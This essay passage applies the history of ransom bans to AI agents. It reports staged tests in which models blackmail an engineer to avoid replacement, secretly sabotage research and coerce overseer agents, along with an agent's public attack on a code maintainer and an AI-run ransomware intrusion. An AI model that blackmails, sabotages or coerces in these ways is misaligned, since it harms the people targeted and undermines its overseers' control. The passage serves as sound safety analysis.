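Whether a legal ban stops people from paying depends on whom it covers. There is little evidence that bans stop families. Italians found ways around the freeze, and Nigerians kept paying regardless of the law. In Colombia, the necessity defence may cover companies as well as families. *Ransom Payments and State of Necessity under Colombia Law* (2012), a legal opinion, concluded that companies could lawfully pay a terrorist organisation if they meant to protect the hostage.

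Companies and public bodies are more likely than families to obey a ransom ban, because they have lawyers and auditors and usually risk money or data instead of a relative's life. The best sign is that Evil Corp apparently felt it had to disguise its ransomware after American sanctions made it illegal to pay the group.

Still, most of the recent growth in refusals to pay has happened without a ban. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that half of the security company GuidePoint's 18 negotiation clients paid in the third quarter of 2025, compared with about six of 29 a year later. Those samples are tiny, but Coveware also found that nearly 80 per cent of its cases in the third quarter of 2026 ended without payment. One reason it gives is that victims who pay usually still have to report the breach.

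## What the record suggests about extortion among AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and can interact with other systems and people. Companies already use agents to write code, review documents and arrange meetings, and some of these agents deal with other owners' agents. One agent could threaten another much as a kidnapper threatens a family. There is good evidence that some AI models make threats in tests that give them a reason to. There is much less evidence on how agents respond to threats, and almost none on whether refusing to concede deters anyone from making them.

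### Blackmail in staged tests

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated workplaces. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the best-known test. A model at a fictional company read emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. It could accept its replacement or threaten to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

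The researchers said they had deliberately forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real workplaces usually offer other options. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use, but they show that the models could spot leverage over a person and use it.

No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, according to Anthropic's 2026 post *Teaching Claude why*. *From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 forum post, reports a rerun of the test on 22 models from nine developers, with 100 runs for each set of instructions. One set told the model not to endanger people.

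| Model | Blackmail, ordinary instructions | Blackmail, told not to endanger people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer Google model, blackmailed in 95 per cent of runs, so the improvement is not general across the industry.

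The zeros may partly reflect models recognising the test. In a report quoted by Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, Anthropic wrote that Haiku 4.5 often said it was in a test, so the company did not trust the results to represent real situations. But recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave well. In a different simulation, described in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test more often than any other model, yet it secretly sabotaged a research project in 11 of 20 runs.

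Lynch and colleagues also mention a real incident. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This is not quite extortion, because the agent inflicted the harm without threatening it first.

### An extortion attack run by an AI agent

Criminals have also begun to use agents for extortion. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Sysdig believes is the first in which a language model did all the technical work. The model broke into one server, moved on to a company's database, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. When a login failed, it found the cause and fixed it in 31 seconds.

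Paying would not have helped the victim, because the agent never saved the key. The ransom might not have reached the criminals either, because the Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from programmers' manuals. Clark could not tell whether the model had copied it from its training data or the attackers controlled it.

Clark later clarified in interviews that a person had chosen the victim, set up the servers and supplied the stolen password for the database. Early reports had suggested that no human took part. Сизов (2026) summarises the interviews in Ukrainian in *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини*. The agent replaced the skilled intruder but not the criminal who decides whether an attack is worth making, so for now a refusal to pay still has to influence a human being.

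### Threats between agents

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first study of coercion between AI agents as a separate ability. In three of their settings, one agent asked an overseer agent to approve something the overseer should reject, such as code with a security flaw. The researchers told the first agent to win approval by coercion and gave it tools to do so. In a data-protection review, for example, it could file complaints about the overseer or report a named employee to the personnel department, and the overseer could see that it had done this.

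Telling an agent to coerce raised the approval rate by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was about 15 points in runs where the agent actually attempted coercion and otherwise followed its instructions. Even the smaller figure may exaggerate the effect of threats, because a coercing agent could keep trying after a rejection, whereas the comparison runs ended at the overseer's first decision. Threats also nearly always came with ordinary arguments. Kimi K2.6 made threats in 98 per cent of its runs and Claude Opus 4.6 almost never did, yet each won approval in 18 per cent of its runs.

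Overseers that rejected a request after a threat usually mentioned the coercion, and in 77 per cent of these rejections they said it had no bearing on the decision.

Another setting is closer to bargaining between equals. Two agents arrange a meeting for their users, and one of them wants a particular time. That agent got its preferred time in 2.7 per cent of runs when instructed to negotiate fairly and in 53.5 per cent when instructed to coerce, but with coercion up to 44.7 per cent of runs ended with no meeting. Most of these failures came when the other agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Smith and colleagues scored the preferred time as 1, an acceptable time as 0.5 and no meeting as 0. An agent that could have had an acceptable time therefore gains by holding out for its preferred time only if it succeeds more than half the time, and coercion barely passed that mark.

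These experiments measure how often targets concede, which is p in the expected-gain formula, but they can't measure deterrence. The threateners were following instructions and every run started afresh, so no threatener could learn to avoid targets that refuse. A better experiment would let threateners choose among many targets over many rounds, include some targets that always refuse, and count the threats each target received. Smith and colleagues cite war games in which language models made threats and carried them out, but the researchers who ran those games treated threats as one part of general strategy. There also seems to be no documented case of one company's agent extorting something from another's.

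Without such evidence, the best available approach is to check whether AI agents meet the conditions that seemed to matter in the human cases.

### Can an agent prove that it will refuse?

A government may want to break its no-concessions pledge once it knows who the hostages are. An AI agent might avoid this problem if others could read its code and see that it will never concede.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before acting. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If both players submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and betrays any other program, both programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

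In the same way, an agent's owner could publish a program that never pays. A threatener that read the program would see that no threat could earn anything.

But Tennenholtz also proved that readable programs allow many other outcomes. Any result that the players could produce together can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if everyone else were trying to hurt it. In extortion, this condition is very easy to meet. Suppose a threatener can spend 10 to do 300 worth of damage. The target can't guarantee itself a loss smaller than 300, so an outcome in which it pays 250 meets the condition. The threatener's program does the damage unless it reads a program that pays 250, and the target's owner submits such a program because losing 250 is better than losing 300. There is also an equilibrium in which the target never pays and the threatener never attacks.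 Being able to read each other's code doesn't determine which of these two equilibria the players reach.

The exact-copy program is also fragile, since two programs that do the same thing but differ by one space would defect against each other. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, looked for programs that don't depend on an exact match.

Language models are much harder to read than programs of a few lines. A model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet inspect them and be sure how the model will respond to a particular threat. A threatener would also need proof that the agent is running the model it shows and that the owner can't replace that model during the negotiation.

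The practical substitute is testing. If an agent refuses all of 100 test threats, its true rate of conceding could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 2 per cent would take about 150 refusals in a row. These figures assume that real threats resemble the test threats, but a real threatener will look for wording that works. Still, agents have an advantage over families and cabinets, which nobody could test this way.

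### Racing to commit first

Threateners can commit themselves too. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents that choose actions for their consequences may want to make commitments as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can lead to disaster.

Suppose a threatener can spend 10 to do 300 worth of damage to a target. If the target makes an unbreakable commitment to refuse first, and the threatener knows it, the threatener would only lose 10 by attacking. If the threatener first commits to attacking anyone who refuses, the target does better to pay. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before the other. If both commit before either learns what the other has done, the attack goes ahead, and the threatener loses 10 and the target 300.

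Something like this happened in the Mitrione case in Uruguay, where the president and the Tupamaros had both committed themselves in public. But AI agents with unbreakable commitments could not back down, whereas people can usually find a way to do so.

When AI agents can predict each other, a target that expects a threatener never to back down may concede as soon as the threat arrives. This gives threateners a reason to become agents that never back down. A target might defend itself by choosing its own policy before considering what the threatener will do. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about AI far more capable than humans, originally relied on this idea. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw and now suggests only that a related method might keep a small clash between commitments from growing into a disaster.

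Another proposal is a waiting period in which each side announces its commitment but can still withdraw it after seeing the other's. This would help agents that want to avoid accidentally making incompatible commitments. A threatener that expects to win by committing first would have little reason to wait, unless the system in which the agents meet recognises only commitments made this way.

Commitment races between AI agents are still a theoretical worry, and no experiment shows how often they would occur. But they weaken the claim that agents will make refusal work simply because they can bind themselves to refusing. The same technology lets a threatener bind itself to carrying out its threat, which most kidnappers could not do convincingly.

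### Owners who pay instead

An agent acts for an owner, who may be a person or an organisation. If the agent refuses a demand, the threatener can take the demand to the owner. In the attack that Clark describes, the AI left its note in a database for a human to find. The owner is then in much the same position as an American hostage's family. An agent that never concedes protects its owner from extortion only if the owner refuses too, and the owner faces all the pressures that made families and companies pay.

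Owners can at least limit what an agent can give away. An agent that can't spend more than 20 without a human signature is like a family under an asset freeze. Unlike the freeze, the limit is in place before any threat arrives, and threateners can check it by asking for more, which avoids the danger that they won't believe it. But a spending limit protects only money. In most of the experiments by Smith and colleagues, the concession was an approval, and an overseer has to be able to approve things to be useful.

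Hidden concessions may be harder to find among agents than among people, even though owners can record every word an agent writes. Smith and colleagues looked at 943 approvals that came after a threat. In the overseers' approval messages, 71 sentences mentioned the threats or their costs, and none gave them as a reason for approving. The threats may have made no difference, and the arguments alone may have persuaded the overseers. Or the overseers may have given in to the threats and used the arguments as a respectable excuse, as governments often do. An auditor reading the records could not tell which happened, and so could not enforce a rule against conceding.

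A concession between businesses could also be a slightly worse price or a contract with a particular supplier, as it sometimes is in Palermo.

### When threats cost almost nothing

In the first section's example, kidnapping for a ransom of 100 was profitable only if more than 30 per cent of families paid. A criminal with an AI agent may have far lower costs. Clark thinks an attack costs close to nothing if the agent runs on an AI service that somebody else pays for.

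If the ransom is still 100, there are no other rewards, and each threat costs 1 to make and carries an expected penalty of 1, the expected gain is 100p − 2, where p is the probability that a target concedes. Threats are therefore profitable if more than 2 per cent of targets concede. They would still be profitable under a rule that persuaded 97 targets in 100 to refuse, even though such a rule would be more successful than any ransom ban so far.

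At that rate, someone who makes 10,000 threats collects 300 ransoms and makes a profit of 10,000 after costs and penalties. The other 9,700 targets refuse. If the threatener does 300 worth of damage to each of them, the total damage is about 2.9 million, almost 300 times the profit.

Threateners may not bother to carry out so many threats, since doing so takes effort and brings in nothing. But if they never do, targets will learn to ignore them. Suppose carrying out a threat costs 5. Threats then pay only if more than 6.7 per cent of targets concede. Other changes move the break-even point much further:

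| Situation | Share of targets that must concede |
| --- | --- |
| Starting point | 2% |
| Carrying out each refused threat costs 5 | 6.7% |
| Agents can hand over at most 20 | 10% |
| The chance of a penalty of 200 rises from 0.5% to 10% | 21% |
| The lower limit and the higher chance of a penalty together | Threats never pay |

In the last row, making threats is unprofitable even if no one refuses, because a threatener could collect at most 20, while the costs and expected penalties come to 21.

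Rewards other than a concession matter more when making a threat costs little. A kidnapper with costs of 30 needs publicity or some other benefit worth more than 30 to gain from taking a hostage without a ransom, while a threatener with costs of 2 needs a benefit worth more than 2. In the attack that Clark describes, the agent also collected passwords and keys to other AI services, which may well have been worth more than that. The reward isn't money when an AI model blackmails an engineer to avoid replacement. If the threat merely delays the replacement, the model may have gained something even though nobody formally conceded.

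### Easier targets and other methods

Kidnappers often learned a hostage's nationality too late for a government's policy to influence them. An AI agent could announce its policy at the start of every conversation, and threateners could then avoid agents that always refuse. That would benefit those agents' owners, but some of the threats would presumably move to people and to agents that are more likely to concede. If making a threat takes no more effort than checking an agent's policy, threateners may not read the announcement. They would threaten everyone, as senders of junk email do, and agents that always refuse would still receive threats, although their owners would not pay.

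Threateners can also change their method. Smith and colleagues told some agents to deceive the overseer instead of coercing it, and this raised approvals by 31 percentage points, compared with 6 for coercion. Overseers that recognised and disregarded threats often believed false statements. Making agents immune to threats could therefore push attackers towards fraud, much as airport metal detectors led terrorists to switch from hijacking to kidnapping. That might be an improvement, since a failed lie does no damage. But a no-concessions rule doesn't protect an agent from deception, because the agent doesn't know it is conceding anything.

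### What there is to capture

The best-supported explanation for falls in kidnapping was a higher risk of capture. This deterrent is hard to apply to an AI agent, because nobody can imprison it and its owner can copy it or restart it under a new name. Any penalty has to fall on the people behind it. In principle, the human who chose the victim and rented the servers in the JADEPUFFER attack is as hard to catch as any other ransomware criminal.

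A few results hint that the risk of discovery can influence a model directly. In *From 8B to Frontier*, GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 71 per cent of runs when its instructions mentioned that a compliance team would review its actions, and in 95 per cent when they stated that no human would see what it did. For DeepSeek V3.2, the rates were 94 and 98 per cent. The mention of a compliance team may have worked as a hint to behave well rather than as a warning that someone would catch the model, and the post acknowledges that its data can't separate these explanations. Either way, GPT-4.1 was not much deterred, since it still blackmailed in most runs when told of the review.

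Requiring agents to prove who owns them before they can deal with other agents would probably do more. The owner of an agent that made a threat could then be identified, and could lose access or be sued. In the table above, raising the chance of a penalty to 10 per cent increased the break-even point tenfold. Criminals would stay outside such a system, so agents would also have to ignore demands from anyone unidentified.

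### Forbidding threats instead of concessions

In all the human cases, making the threat was already illegal, and governments added rules against conceding because they could not catch enough criminals. Before anyone uses an AI agent, its developers can train it not to make threats, which would be like raising a population in which hardly anyone is willing to kidnap.

A rule against making threats leaves victims no worse off if it fails to deter, whereas a failed rule against conceding can leave them worse off than no rule, because they suffer the harm instead of conceding to avoid it. A rule against threats also requires nothing of victims, so the objection that ransom bans punish the wrong person doesn't apply.

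Some evidence suggests that training works. When Smith and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to coerce an overseer, it refused in 95 per cent of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 obeyed, making threats in nearly every run and using a tool that put a named person at greater risk of harm in 64 to 91 per cent of runs.

Anthropic found that some training methods reduce misbehaviour much more than others. Training a model on examples of good behaviour in situations very like the tests reduced its average rate of blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the values behind the good behaviour, the rate fell to 3 per cent. Training on very different examples, in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas, worked equally well with far less data. Anthropic also warns that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never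 blackmailed anyone in the tests, misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. A model that has learned not to blackmail an engineer could still threaten a rival's purchasing agent.

Criminals are a harder problem, because a rule against threatening doesn't bind them and they will choose a model that lets them break it. Anyone can download and modify DeepSeek V4 Pro, which blackmailed in 99 per cent of runs under ordinary instructions. It also doesn't help much if most models refuse to threaten. Halving the number of people willing to kidnap might roughly halve the kidnappings, but if 95 per cent of AI models refuse, the remaining 5 per cent can each make 20 times as many threats at little extra cost.

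Either rule also needs a definition of a threat that an agent can apply. A buyer's agent that says it will go to another supplier unless the price comes down is bargaining, because the buyer would have a reason to leave anyway. An agent that says it will flood the supplier with false complaints is extorting. Some cases in the experiments fall in between. The tool that Claude models used most often in the coercion tests logged an unfinished review as an obstacle to releasing the software, and the review may really have been one. A rule against threatening that covered such cases would stop agents from giving honest warnings, and a similarly broad rule against conceding would stop them from acting on those warnings.

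A company that runs a marketplace for agents can forbid threats and expel owners who break the rule, which leaves few threats for agents to refuse. On the open internet nobody can expel those owners, so the main defences are refusing to give in to threats and limiting what agents can give away.

### Who bears the harm

When an agent refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the harm falls on the agent's owner or someone else rather than the agent. A family that refuses to pay under a ransom ban, by contrast, shares in the loss. Some threats in the coercion experiments targeted a named employee, and overseers often refused even though this put that person at greater risk. An overseer that approved dangerous code to protect one employee would be a bad overseer, but the employee had no say in the decision.

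This makes refusal easier for agents than for families, and it should also make people more careful about asking agents to refuse. A company could sell an agent that never gives in, while its customers or their employees suffer the harm when threats are carried out.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested a way to reduce this harm without changing who wins. In their example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent will be as likely to give in as before. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob's business is unharmed. Preventing the burning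 is called a surrogate goal because it stands in for what Bob really cares about.

To see whether language models could do this, the researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. Instructing a model to treat the two alike worked poorly, but two other methods did much better. One was extra training, which they tried on GPT-3.5, now an old model. The other used one prompt to check whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, a second to rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and a third, which didn't mention surrogate goals, to get the model's response. This method also had the fewest side effects, because the model handled everything else as it normally would.

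A surrogate goal does not deter threats. The chance of a concession, the amount and the threatener's costs all stay the same, so anyone who would have threatened Bob before still would. Alice must also believe that the agent really cares about the burning, and she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, since both cost her the same. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats. But if Alice failed to notice the surrogate goal, his agent would refuse more often than he wanted.

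Still, surrogate goals address the harm to victims when refusal fails, which did most to undermine refusal among humans. The Red Army Faction could not have been persuaded to threaten to destroy a banknote instead of killing a hostage. Two AI agents might agree to such a substitution if both owners wanted to avoid waste, but a criminal who needs victims to be afraid would not cooperate.

### Does the human record apply to AI agents at all?

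Someone who thinks the human record doesn't apply to AI agents could argue that it never tested refusal properly. Families paid in secret, governments gave in when the hostages mattered enough, and courts and voters turned against the rules. People could not keep refusing, but an AI agent might be good at it. Developers could give millions of copies of an agent the same policy and test it thousands of times. The agent would feel no grief, and it would often be risking money rather than a life. AI threateners might also be easier to deter than human ones. The kidnappers in Selten's model sometimes kill in anger, but an AI threatener might calculate correctly and leave firm refusers alone. On this view, the models of the 1970s and 1980s describe AI agents better than they described human kidnappers.

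No human case shows what would happen if practically every target refused to pay and every threatener knew it, so the poor record of ransom bans is weak evidence that such refusal would fail. In a closed system, where agents deal only with other identified agents and owners can't step in to pay, the theory that refusal deters threats may be a better guide than the history of ransom bans in Italy or Colombia.

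But few agents work in such a system. Most act for people who can pay in their place, and the criminals who use AI for extortion are still human. Refusal is also less effective when extortion is cheap to carry out. Italian kidnappers had to feed and guard a hostage for weeks, so a moderate fall in payments could have made kidnapping unprofitable for some of them. Someone who can threaten thousands of targets for almost nothing will carry on until nearly all of them refuse.

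Identical copies of an agent also share the same weaknesses. Families differ, so a kidnapper who frightened one into paying learned only a little about the next. But if an attacker finds a message that makes one copy of an agent concede, the same message will probably work on every other copy until the developer fixes the problem. The share of targets that concede could then jump from almost zero to almost all in a day, and a long record of perfect refusals would not have revealed the risk.

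Finally, the argument assumes that agents calculate consistently, and today's models don't. A single sentence in its instructions cut DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate of blackmail from 95 per cent of runs to 10 per cent. A threatener can't predict how a target will respond if its policy depends on wording that only its owner can see. Even the owner can't be sure what the agent will do when it faces a form of threat that nobody has tested.
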